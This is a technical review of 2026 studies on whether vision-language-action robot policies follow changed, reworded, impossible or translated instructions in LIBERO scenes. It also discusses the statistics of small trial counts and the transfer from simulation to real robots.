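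A robot that approached an object at random would reach the right one about 17% of the time in the category task and 33% in the attribute task, and every policy did better than that. In the spatial task, which has two objects of the same kind, a random choice would be right half the time. No policy reached the right object more than 51% of the time, so these results give no evidence that any of the four understood the spatial relations.

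The pick-and-place figures also show that scoring by stages measures a later stage poorly when policies rarely reach it. π0.5 lifted the object in 48% of trials and reached the right destination in 37%, so it usually chose the destination correctly once it had lifted the object. The other policies lifted the object in at most 7% of trials, too few to tell much about how well they choose a destination.

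Zhao and colleagues then changed the instruction while keeping 100 category scenes fixed. With the original instruction, π0.5 reached the named object in 74% of trials and lifted it in 48%. When the instruction named another object in the same scene, it reached that object in 72% of trials and lifted it in 53%. These rates are far higher than π0.5's grounding rate on LIBERO-CF, probably because here the policy could not infer the target from the training scenes alone.

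Other trials used a blank instruction, an instruction that named only an "object", or one that named something absent from the scene. The robot reached some object in at least 99% of these trials and lifted one in about 65%. The instruction could change which object the robot grasped, but the robot still grasped something when it had no valid target.

Zhao and colleagues examined the 18 category trials in which π0.5 never reached the right object. In 15 of them, the robot lifted a distractor that resembled the target in some obvious way, such as a yellow lotion bottle when the instruction asked for a yellow lemon. If that bottle had not been in the scene, responding only to the word "yellow" would have been enough to find the lemon.

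### How much a handful of trials can show

Robot trials are slow, and many of the figures in this field come from 10 or 20 of them. A robot that fails all 20 trials could still have a true success rate of about 14%. If its true rate is p, the probability of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)²⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches 13.9%. Some researchers use a two-sided limit, which is looser. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that, under this limit, a robot that succeeds in all 20 trials could have a true rate as low as 83.2%.

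For results between the extremes, a common choice is the Wilson interval. With n trials and an observed rate p̂, its 95% limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z ≈ 1.96.

For ten trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists intervals of 2–40% for one success, 6–51% for two and 49–94% for eight. In the cups and Pringles example, the results of one and two successes are therefore indistinguishable. The difference in attempts, two out of ten versus eight out of ten, is much harder to explain by chance.

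Comparing two policies takes more trials than most teams can run. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) asks authors to state the number of trials as well as the percentage. In its example, one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). Despite this gap, there is an 11% probability that the second policy is better.

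Better test design can yield more information from the same number of trials. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) runs both instructions of a pair in the same scene with the same random seed, so that differences between scenes do not affect the comparison. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offers a statistical procedure that lets testers stop once they have enough evidence and use finer scores than success or failure.

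These calculations assume that trials are independent, and repeated trials of one task often are not. Hou and Zhao report zero successes in 260 trials in which they changed the destination, with 20 trials on each of 13 tasks. If all 260 were independent, the true success rate would almost certainly be below 1.2%. But if a policy that fails a task once tends to fail it every time, the experiment has closer to 13 independent observations, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 21%. The trials are strong evidence about those 13 tasks but much weaker evidence about changed destinations in general.

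The same applies to InstructMove. Zhao and colleagues found that repeated evaluations varied by no more than five percentage points, but a result of 50% from 100 trials has a 95% interval of roughly 40–60%. If the repeats used the same scenes, they would not measure how much the result depends on which scenes the team generated.

### From simulation to real robots

Large numbers of trials are practical mainly in simulation, where scores may not predict performance on physical robots. INT-ACT builds on SimplerEnv, whose results track those on physical robots, but Fang, Zhang and colleagues did not check whether this holds for the tasks they added, and they list the lack of real-world tests as a limitation.

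InstructMove's real-robot experiments test the value of simulated data for training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on different mixtures of data and ran 50 trials with each version, surrounding the target with at least five similar distractors. The robot reached the right object in 19 trials after training on 200 real demonstrations and in 26 after training on 200 simulated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. After training on 2,000 simulated and 200 real demonstrations, it reached the right object in 34 trials, a clear improvement on the 19. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether a policy that ranks higher in their simulator also ranks higher on a real robot.

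The broad pattern of failure seems to carry over from simulation to real robots, but it is less clear whether the size of the effect does. Jiang and colleagues found a strong preference for the habitual object in both settings. In real-robot trials by Fang and colleagues, π0.5 attempted the correct object in between 20% of trials (for the left cup) and 100% (for a can of Sprite). Its average grounding rate in simulation was 30.8%, but the figures are not directly comparable because the real robot used a different version of π0.5, which had been trained on one demonstration of each of these tasks. Grounding rates depend on the scenes tested and the policy's training, so a simulated rate should not be relied on to predict how a robot will behave in someone's kitchen.

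## What do robots do when told to use a different object in a familiar scene?

Robots mostly keep using the object they were trained to use in that scene. In 2026, several teams took scenes a policy had been trained on, left every object in place and changed only the instruction. Their policies and scoring rules differed, but in most of these tests the robot carried out the instructed task far less often than the task it had practised in that scene.

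### Results on LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues wrote 50 counterfactual tasks for LIBERO-CF and ran each 50 times. In the CF-Spatial suite, the instruction names an object that was only part of the background in training. In CF-Object, it names a different object from the usual one, and CF-Long does the same in longer tasks. In CF-OOD (for "out of distribution"), it names objects that do not appear in the fine-tuning data. They tested published checkpoints that had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, and for OpenVLA-OFT they used the version that covers all four LIBERO suites.

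In each cell below, the first number is for the instructed task and the second is for the habitual one. All columns except the last give grounding rates as percentages.

| Policy | CF-Spatial | CF-Object | CF-Long | CF-OOD | Average | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 / 84.7 | 2.0 / 99.6 | 4.0 / 62.9 | 6.0 / 87.3 | 4.7 / 83.6 | 0.4 / 78.6 |
| π0 | 70.9 / 37.1 | 6.0 / 59.4 | 20.4 / 83.1 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 28.8 / 63.0 | 9.6 / 45.0 |
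| π0.5 | 39.3 / 61.3 | 11.4 / 68.8 | 51.6 / 58.4 | 20.7 / 74.0 | 30.8 / 65.6 | 13.2 / 60.9 |

OpenVLA-OFT behaves almost as if the instruction had not changed. On CF-Object, it completes the old task in 97.6% of trials, compared with 98.4% when the instruction asks for that task.

The two π policies respond more. The newer one, π0.5, has the higher grounding rate on average and on three of the four suites. On CF-Spatial, π0 has the higher rate and also completes the instructed task more often (34.4% of trials against 24.4%). Fang and colleagues place the failures on a spectrum from weak to strong reliance on vision, but a policy's position on it evidently depends on the scenes.

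X-VLA, a policy with 0.9 billion parameters, is even less consistent across suites. On CF-Long it completed the instructed task in 47.6% of trials and the habitual one in only 9.1%. On CF-Object it never completed the instructed task. Its average success rate, 13.8%, is almost the same as π0.5's and is a poor guide to how it behaves in any one suite.

In the only independent check so far, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, reran three of the suites with π0.5, leaving out CF-Long. Their success rates are within half a percentage point of the originals. Their measure of object choice is stricter, normally counting only the first object the gripper closes on, and it gives lower figures: 30.3% on CF-Spatial, 7.4% on CF-Object and 15.5% on CF-OOD. This suggests that roughly a quarter to a third of the contacts counted in the grounding rate were not the robot's first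 grasp.

### With the habitual object gone

To test whether the robots failed because they could not perform the tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the habitual object from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same instructions again. Averaged over the three policies, the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. For π0.5, success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. So in many of the original failures, the robot could perform the instructed task but was diverted by the habitual object.

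That does not explain all of them. OpenVLA-OFT still touched the named object in only 31.9% of trials after its usual target had gone.

The same tendency appears in longer tasks on real robots. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When they told it to put the banana on first, it often started with the apple anyway. When they asked for only the apple, it frequently added the banana too.

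### Which part of the instruction changes

LangGap covers more kinds of change. Hou and Zhao ran π0.5 on 40 original LIBERO tasks and on their 59 new tasks in the same scenes, with 20 trials of each task. The success rate was 93.8% on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

| What the new instruction changes | Tasks | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which kind of object to handle | 38 | 223 of 760 | 29.3% |
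| Which of several identical objects to handle | 5 | 11 of 100 | 11.0% |
| The action (opening a drawer) | 3 | 19 of 60 | 31.7% |
| The destination | 13 | 0 of 260 | 0.0% |

Most of these averages combine very uneven results. A single task produced nine of the 11 successes with identical objects. The robot opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 trials and the bottom drawer in none. π0.5 succeeded in three of 160 trials when the new instruction named a ramekin or a box of cookies instead of the bowl, but it fetched the new object 37.7% of the time in LIBERO-Object scenes.

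The results are most uniform for changed destinations. Hou and Zhao conclude that π0.5 almost completely ignores the words for where an object should go, which is too strong as a general claim about the policy. Some LIBERO-Goal tasks differ only in where the bowl should end up, and π0.5 completes about 98% of trials in that suite. In InstructMove, it usually chose the right destination once it had lifted the object. Twelve of the 13 changed-destination tasks come from LIBERO-Spatial, where every demonstration ends with a bowl on the plate, so π0.5 had probably learned to ignore the destination in those scenes.

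Hou and Zhao also tested π0, which scored 8.6% on the new tasks, and π0-FAST, which scored 2.7%. They suggest that the design of π0-FAST may make it rely more on visual patterns. However, both policies also did badly on the original tasks (48.3% and 47.5%), although π0 scores above 90% on LIBERO in other teams' tests. Something in the set-up probably hurt both policies in general, so comparing them with π0.5 isn't a fair test of their use of language.

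### Real robots and world-action models

In addition to their earlier tests with random nouns and sentences, Jiang and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment in which every instruction was valid. In each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, they replaced the target's name with the name of each other object on the table in turn, so "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" became "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The movement and destination stayed the same. They repeated this in six real scenes containing the same six objects in different layouts.

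The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot made a committed approach to an object, followed by the percentage in which it completed the task with that object.

| Setting | Policy | Original object | Newly named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 86.5 / 69.5 | 13.0 / 11.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 96.5 / 90.9 | 1.3 / 0.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 98.3 / 95.0 | 0.5 / 0.0 |
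| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 96.3 / 84.4 | 1.8 / 1.3 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 80.8 / 74.2 | 10.8 / 5.8 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 94.2 / 90.8 | 4.2 / 3.3 |

The two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, did no better than the VLA policies. Learning to predict future video frames is evidently not enough to make a policy follow instructions.

Poor grasping can explain little of these failures. In LIBERO-Object, each of the ten objects is the target in one of the ten training scenes, so the policies had been trained on every grasp and every name. But the training never included, for example, a request for the milk in the scene where the ketchup was the target.

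Three teams have asked π0.5 to fetch a different object in LIBERO-Object scenes. It succeeded 5.8% of the time in tests by Fang and colleagues, 11.5% in tests by Jiang and colleagues, and 37.7% in tests by Hou and Zhao, compared with about 98% with the original instructions. The choice of objects may account for much of the spread, since Hou and Zhao's results for individual changed-object tasks ranged from 0% to 80%. The 11.5% figure is probably the most representative, because Jiang and colleagues used every alternative object in every scene.

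### Two kinds of habit

Zhang, Li and colleagues found that some policies, when told to use a different object in a familiar scene, recognise the scene and do what they always do there, but others do not.

The experiment relies on the target in LIBERO-Object always standing in one of two fixed places. The researchers chose five scenes and gave each one a familiar instruction from another scene. The robot could go to three spots: the scene's usual target, the place where the newly named object had stood in training (which now held something else), or the named object itself. The researchers recorded where the gripper first closed.

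| Policy | Trials | Scene's usual target | Named object's old place | Named object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The new instruction did not change where the gripper closed for OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA. It had a large effect on the three π policies, but they moved the arm to a remembered place instead of to the object. For example, a robot told to fetch the milk goes to where the milk used to be and picks up whatever is there now. The gripper first closed on the right object in only two of the 1,000 trials.

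Neither behavior counts as following the instruction, and the two need different fixes. A policy with the first behavior needs to give the instruction more weight, but that could make the error worse in a policy with the second.

LIBERO-CF results do not always show whether a policy ignored the instruction and went to the scene's usual target, or went to the place where the named object stood during training. If both objects stood in the same place during training, the gripper goes to the usual target in both cases, and the trial counts as "biased". π0 and π0.5 may therefore have been responding to the words in some of their biased contacts on CF-Object.

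This finding is hard to reconcile with that of Jiang and colleagues, in which π0.5 approached the original object in 86.5% of LIBERO-Object trials. They included objects that had shared a training place with the original target, which would raise that share. But if π0.5 usually went to the named object's place in training, it should often have reached a third object in the remaining scenes, and this happened in at most 0.5% of trials. The two teams may have used different checkpoints or counted approaches differently.

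In a small test, another policy also responded to certain words with a fixed movement, regardless of the scene. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recombines instructions and layouts in a coffee-making task, where the robot must choose an object by position (top or bottom) or by colour (red or blue). GR00T N1.6 chose correctly in 100% of trials with position words and 5% of trials with colour words. Guessing would give 50%, so the colour word did guide the arm, but nearly always to the wrong object. In training, "red" had been paired with a downward movement, and the policy made that movement wherever the red object was.

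### Instructions that cannot be carried out

All the tasks so far were feasible. Other tests use impossible instructions, such as to use an object that isn't there, to see whether the robot refrains from acting.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, introduce ICBench, which makes small changes to the instructions of 30 LIBERO tasks so that they contradict the scene. It has four types of contradiction: a wrong attribute for the object ("white bowl" when the only bowls are black), a wrong attribute for the destination, both at once, and a wrong spatial relation ("under the cabinet" instead of "on the cabinet"). A trial counts as a success if the robot completes the original task, so a high score is bad. These are the results for LIBERO-Goal, in per cent:

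| Instruction | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| Wrong object attribute | 90.2 | 93.8 | 97.8 |
| Wrong destination attribute | 84.4 | 90.4 | 98.2 |
| Both attributes wrong | 88.2 | 94.2 | 98.4 |
| Wrong spatial relation | 76.4 | 93.6 | 90.2 |

On the Spatial and Object suites, no policy fell below 88%. The Goal results are more informative because only the sentence can identify the task there. Even so, changing "on" to "under" usually made no difference. This is consistent with the policies treating each familiar sentence as a label, which they can still recognise when one word is wrong.

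Zhang, Zhu and colleagues hold that a perfectly grounded policy would score zero on every contradiction. That is debatable when the instruction gives an object the wrong attribute. A person asked for the white bowl who sees only black ones might well hand over a black one, and because every bowl in LIBERO's training data was black, a policy didn't need to learn the adjective. The spatial contradictions are better evidence of poor grounding, since a policy that puts the bottle on top of the cabinet when told to put it under the cabinet has clearly not followed the instruction.

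Failing to complete the task also doesn't show that the robot detected a problem with the instruction. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) pairs 1,413 impossible LIBERO tasks with valid versions that begin from the same starting position. The impossible tasks include self-contradictory instructions, missing objects, false descriptions of the layout and physically infeasible actions. Across eight VLA policies, the impossible instructions lowered completion of the original task by between 17.3 and 56.2 percentage points, more than most of the drops in ICBench. But in the pairs where the robot succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the impossible one, it often still approached the original object, started along a similar path and moved with little hesitation. Hou and colleagues call this "failed persistence".

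The similar paths are weak evidence by themselves, because the comparison covers only the first 20 actions, and different tasks in one scene may begin alike. The robots' continued approach to the original object is stronger evidence. Hou and colleagues also tried asking the policies to check whether the task was possible before acting. This did not reliably help, and some policies performed worse on valid tasks when the request was added, perhaps because the extra text was unfamiliar.

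In two other studies, impossible requests also did little to stop robots. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are fairly insensitive to the names of absent objects but react strongly to an empty instruction. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* finds that all six checkpoints tested on LIBERO-Goal started moving in every trial, even when the instruction was empty, and five often completed a task nobody had requested. In two GR00T checkpoints, the instruction determined which task the robot carried out but not whether it moved.

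These results are not very surprising, because the policies learn by imitating demonstrations in which a person always carries out a valid instruction. No demonstration shows someone declining an instruction.

#### Reaching for something that is not there

An instruction can also become impossible to follow because the scene changes. Zhou and colleagues kept the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" but removed the salad dressing. The robot reached to where the bottle normally stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the robot picked up the soup.

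These are single demonstrations of one task, but Zhang, Li and colleagues ran larger tests of the same behaviour in the LIBERO-PRO scenes where the target swaps places with another object and the instruction stays the same. Five of their six policies first closed the gripper at the target's old position in 796 of 800 trials, and never on the target. The sixth, π0.5, found the target in 42 of 200 trials.

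In a further test, they moved three LIBERO-Goal objects to new positions and left the old places empty. π0.5 reached the object in every trial when it had moved less than 20 centimetres, in 55% of trials at 20 to 30 centimetres, and in 24% beyond that. OpenVLA-OFT reached it in at most 5% of trials at any distance. OpenVLA-OFT may likewise have kept reaching for the empty spot after Fang and colleagues removed its habitual target, which would explain why it still touched the named object in fewer than a third of those trials.

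### Is narrow fine-tuning to blame?

The worst of these results come from scenes where the policy had learned only one task. One could argue that the tests measure the effects of narrow fine-tuning, and that the same policy would follow instructions if its training had required it to.

There is good evidence that the training data matters this much. The published π0.5 checkpoint succeeds about 98% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, where it was trained on ten tasks in one scene, but mostly fails when told to use a new object in LIBERO-Object, where it was trained on one task per scene. The same network produced both results, so the difference must come from what it learned about each scene. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) finds the same pattern with empty and incorrect prompts. Every policy it tested on both LIBERO and MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks, succeeded with these prompts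 at least twice as often when the scene made the task clear as when it did not. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on InstructMove's scenes, which always contain several plausible targets, it reached a newly named object almost as often as the original one.

Real-robot trials by Fang and colleagues support the same conclusion. They started from a version of π0.5 already trained on a large collection of recordings from the same type of robot arm, and fine-tuned it on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene. They also varied the number of extra demonstrations for four alternative tasks. With none, the robot succeeded in three of 40 trials. With one demonstration of each alternative task it succeeded in eight, and with two it succeeded in 22. That is a large gain from very few demonstrations, given the 20 used for the original task. Some of it may come from better handling of the objects,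 and the robot still picked up the right-hand cup in only two of ten attempts.

The robot could also follow some instructions without any demonstrations of them. In a scene where it had learned to pick up a cup, it picked up a Rubik's Cube in five of ten trials and a basketball in six, although neither object was in the fine-tuning data. In four of the five failures with the cube, it went for the cup. The robot seems to have kept its ability to find the cube by name from earlier training, but fine-tuning on the cup sometimes overrode it.

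Narrow data is not the whole cause. OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0.5 and X-VLA all learned from LIBERO demonstrations, yet their average grounding rates on LIBERO-CF range from 4.7% to 37.3%. Zhang, Li and colleagues also found that OpenVLA-OFT and the π policies had formed different habits in the same scenes. Something in each policy's design or earlier training must affect what it learns from such data. The researchers trace one difference between π0 and π0.5 to pretraining, during which π0 lost much of the VLM's tendency to connect an object's name with its position in the image, while π0.5 kept it. More varied data may not fully solve the problem either, since Hou and Zhao had only limited success training π0.5 on additional tasks in the same scenes.

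Where narrow fine-tuning causes the failure, the failure still matters, because this is how people normally use these policies. Fang and colleagues point out that users fine-tune a VLA policy on a small set of tasks and expect its broad pretraining to let it handle others. Nobody can demonstrate every request that might come up in a kitchen. If a policy follows instructions before fine-tuning but stops after 20 demonstrations of picking up a cup, it has lost the ability that was the main reason for starting from a VLM.

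## Why does rewording an instruction change what the robot does?

A robot that often does its usual task even when told to do another can still be sensitive to the exact wording of an instruction. Watts and Cui found that π0.5 turns on a simulated stove in 100% of trials when told to "switch on the stove" but in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate", although the two instructions mean the same thing in this case.

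### Paraphrases in a single scene

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested rewording systematically, using a language model to write 4,092 paraphrases of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions while leaving the scene unchanged. It used LIBERO-Goal because only the instruction identifies the task in that suite.

The paraphrases change the object's name, the action phrase or both. The name can change in three ways, by adding a word ("gas stove") or by substituting one of two kinds of synonym, such as "cooktop" or "range". The action phrase can change in ten ways. Some are slight, such as "carefully turn on the stove". Others restructure the sentence ("go to the stove and turn it on") or make the request indirect ("could you turn on the stove?" or "the stove is still off"). With the 30 combinations of name and action changes, there are 43 types, most with about 100 paraphrases. Fifteen people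 checked a sample of 205 paraphrases, and a majority judged that all but one should lead to the same behaviour as the original instruction.

The table gives success rates in per cent. "Name kept" includes paraphrases that only add a word to the name.

| Policy | Original instruction | All paraphrases | Name kept | Name replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal only | 97.9 | 64.7 | 90.0 | 41.7 |
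| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four suites | 96.1 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 39.4 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 88.5 | 56.0 |
| π0.5, backbone frozen in fine-tuning | 78.6 | 39.1 | 50.0 | 30.2 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 80.2 | 46.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 66.2 | 29.1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 89.4 | 63.8 |

Paraphrasing lowered success by 22.8 to 51.9 points. If the paraphrases that replaced an object's name had done as well as the rest, π0.5 would have lost 9.1 points instead of 26.2, so by this estimate replaced names account for about 65% of its drop. The share is 76% and 82% for the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, but 38% for VLA-Adapter and 28% for the π0.5 with a frozen backbone. Kim, Kim and colleagues call object names the primary bottleneck, which fits most of the policies, but VLA-Adapter and the frozen-backbone π0.5 lost more to the other changes.

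Training on four times as many tasks did not help OpenVLA-OFT, perhaps because the extra tasks added no new names for the objects in this scene. LIBERO-Goal always uses the same name for each object.

Indirect requests also lower success. Averaged over the seven configurations, success was 82.7% with the action phrase unchanged and about 48% with questions and hints. This drop is weaker evidence of a fault, since a robot that hears "Is the stove heating up?" could reasonably do nothing. When Kim, Kim and colleagues required 12 of the 15 checkers to agree, 22 of the 205 paraphrases did not meet the threshold, and the disagreement was mostly about indirect forms like these.

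The researchers compared the gripper's paths to find out whether the robot chose the wrong task or carried out the right one poorly. For each task, they averaged the successful runs into a reference path. They measured each failed run's distance from this path with dynamic time warping, a method that matches up two paths even if one is slower. They counted a failed run as poor execution if it was no farther from the reference than the farthest successful run, and as a wrong plan otherwise. By this test, 79.5% to 95.5% of failures were wrong plans.

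The method shows that the robot went somewhere unusual, but not that it was attempting another task. Failed runs often last until the time limit, so the method could also classify a robot that missed its grasp and then wandered as having a wrong plan.

### Scoring a paraphrase with PRIDE

A success rate gives the same credit for coping with "carefully turn on the stove" as for coping with "Is the range hot yet?" Kim, Kim and colleagues therefore propose a score called PRIDE, which gives more credit for harder paraphrases. It starts from the distance between the original and the paraphrase:

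D = 1 − [αS_K + (1 − α)S_T]

To compute S_K, the keyword similarity, the method finds the word in the paraphrase most similar to each content word in the original, using numerical representations of word meaning, and averages these similarities. To compute S_T, the structural similarity, it divides the number of edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's by the total number of nodes in both trees, then subtracts the result from 1. The weight α is normally 0.5. The robot earns D points if it succeeds and none if it fails.

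For "turn on the range", the keyword distance (1 − S_K) is 0.34 and the structural distance (1 − S_T) is 0.38, so a success scores 0.36, compared with only 0.06 for "carefully turn on the stove".

The structural distance of 0.38 is odd because "turn on the range" and "turn on the stove" have the same grammar. Each has four words, so 0.38 corresponds to three edits over eight nodes. The parsing software probably analysed the two sentences differently; if the trees had matched, the score would have been 0.17. Scores for single sentences are therefore unreliable, but averages are more useful. Across paraphrase types, success falls as distance rises, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.88 for the seven configurations.

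The totals appear to be scaled so that a policy that always succeeds gets 100. π0.5 scores 65.4, not far below its success rate of 71.4%, while VLA-Adapter scores 36.1 with a success rate of 46.3%. VLA-Adapter's successes therefore come more from the easy paraphrases than π0.5's do.

### Searching for wording that works

Watts and Cui tested smaller changes by comparing instructions that differ by a single edit. Their π0 had already been fine-tuned on rephrased instructions to make it less sensitive to wording. Even so, it performed 61 points better with the word "purple" in the eggplant instruction, and 30 points worse when the same word was added in another task. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered performance by 19 points for π0 and 56 for π0.5. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised performance by 44 points, although the capitalization doesn't change the task.

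The researchers deliberately searched for these extreme cases. They compared 426 pairs of instructions for π0.5 and found a statistically significant gap of at least 18 points in 44% of pairs from tasks in its fine-tuning data. For other tasks the figure was 5%, about what chance could produce at the significance level they used. "Hot plate" may also mislead the robot simply because it contains "plate", the name of another object common in LIBERO.

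Watts and Cui used an oracle phrase search to estimate how much better a policy could do if someone always found the right words. A VLM proposes 16 rewordings of a task, the robot tries each one in simulation, and the VLM receives the scores before proposing the next 16. After three rounds, the researchers retest the best phrase, partly on starting layouts not used in the search.

For π0, Watts and Cui compared tasks whose nouns all appear in the training instructions with tasks that contain unfamiliar nouns. The two groups' success rates differed by 21 points, but by only three with the best phrases the search found. Watts and Cui conclude that much of the apparent failure to generalise to new tasks is a failure to cope with their phrasing. The search shows that the robot had the necessary skills. It is weaker evidence that the policy understood those phrases, because one of 48 attempts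 may trigger the right movement by chance.

A search of this kind requires trying every task in advance, so they also looked for rules that carry over to new tasks. They collected 5,453 pairs of task and phrase and scored each one. For tasks they could simulate, the score was the success rate. For the others, it was the error in the policy's gripper commands compared with a human demonstration, a measure that correlated moderately with success (r = 0.54). The language model Claude condensed this evidence into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" rather than changing it to "dish". A language model then rewrites each instruction once according to these rules before the robot moves, leaving the policy itself unchanged.

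On 12 tasks that were not used to derive the rules, the best set of rules improved π0's success rate by 16–27% in relative terms, or about four to seven percentage points from a base of about 25%. Some of this gain came from rewriting the instructions at all, with or without the rules. Compared with a language model that rewrote instructions without the rules, the gain was 23–29% for convoluted instructions but only 5–11% for natural ones.

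With π0.5 on LIBERO, rules derived in the same way raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks in the fine-tuning data and made no difference on other tasks. The largest gain, 45 points on the few instructions affected, came from replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove". In effect, those rules change a user's words to the ones used in the training data.

### Why LIBERO-Plus found a smaller effect

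Fei and colleagues found that rewritten instructions lowered success by an average of 25.3 points across ten policies, with drops from 14.0 to 49.7. Only one of the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus, which include camera position and lighting, had a smaller average effect. They concluded that the policies are largely insensitive to language variation.

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para both tested two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one trained on one suite at a time and the other on all four together. The first version lost 15.6 points in LIBERO-Plus but 33.2 in LIBERO-Para, and the second lost 14.0 and 32.4.

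The choice of suite can explain the difference. LIBERO-Plus spreads its rewritten instructions almost evenly over the four suites, whereas LIBERO-Para uses only Goal. Judging by the blank-instruction test of Fang and colleagues, making the instruction useless would lower OpenVLA-OFT's score by roughly 28 points in LIBERO-Plus and 88 in LIBERO-Para. As a share of those drops, the rewrites in LIBERO-Plus did more damage than those in LIBERO-Para.

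That may be because some of the rewordings are severe. One kind replaces objects with roundabout descriptions, so that a plate becomes a "flat surface used for holding food". Another adds irrelevant remarks, and a third changes how the sentence states the goal ("make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove"). Both of these can leave the object names unchanged, so an average over all three kinds doesn't show how much the robot's performance depends on those names.

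The results on LIBERO-Goal, where OpenVLA-OFT needs the instruction, support the idea that policies just match keywords. Fei and colleagues thought this unlikely because OpenVLA-OFT's performance hardly dropped even when descriptions replaced the keywords. But a policy that can succeed without the instruction in most scenes doesn't need its keywords there either.

Later results on LIBERO suites depend just as much on the test. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% success for a newer policy, ABot-M0, on the language part of LIBERO-Plus, but notes that this does not show that the policy understands all language variations. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), distractor instructions reduced success to nearly zero for two of seven policies.

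### Other languages

Translation changes nearly every word of an instruction but keeps the meaning. Dong and colleagues found an average drop in success across nine translations, but the drop differed greatly between suites. With Spanish instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.8% of trials on Object and 11.2% on Goal. On Goal, every translation lowered the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 by 81 to 92 percentage points, to about the level they reach with no instruction. In 53 of the 100 failures the researchers examined, the robot made its first irrecoverable error while moving to its target, and in 18 while grasping.

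Some policies do much better than others with a language that never appeared in their robot training. *Beyond English* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on instructions in Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic, and on mixed instructions that keep the key nouns and verbs in English. Several of the policies are built on Qwen3-VL, whose training data included a good deal of Chinese. The table shows the change in success rate on LIBERO-Goal, in percentage points, compared with English instructions.

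| Policy | Chinese | Chinese with English keywords | French | French with English keywords | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | −89.0 | −73.0 | −89.0 | −45.0 | −89.0 |
| π0.5 | −78.0 | −17.0 | −84.5 | −28.0 | −85.0 |
| Qwen3-VL with FAST-style output | −32.0 | −23.0 | −80.0 | −55.0 | −81.0 |
| Qwen3-VL with π-style action expert | −10.5 | −1.0 | −90.0 | −38.0 | −91.0 |
| Qwen3-VL with GR00T-style action expert | −2.0 | +1.0 | −87.0 | −30.5 | −92.5 |

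OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 do little better with a Chinese or French instruction than with no instruction. English keywords restore much of π0.5's success, which again suggests that the policy relies mostly on a few words. The best Qwen3-VL policy does almost as well in Chinese as in English, but it fails in French. With the same VLM, the loss in Chinese ranges from 2 to 32 points depending on how the policy produces its actions.

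*Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos, 2026) trained a policy on LIBERO-Goal in both English and machine-written Greek, keeping its language model frozen. After training, substituting English synonyms in seven of the ten instructions, such as "hob" for "stove" and "cupboard" for "cabinet", lowered success by only 4.7 points on average over three training runs, far less than synonyms did in LIBERO-Para. Rewording the Greek instructions lowered success by 23.3 points, and training on seven Greek phrasings per task instead of one roughly halved that drop.

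The small loss in English shows that synonyms don't always cause a large drop in performance. The frozen language model may be part of the reason, but in LIBERO-Para, π0.5 with a frozen backbone still lost about 20 points when names were replaced. That backbone had already been through robot pretraining, which may help explain the difference. Kirouane and colleagues also tested only one set of ten sentences, which may have been an easy set.

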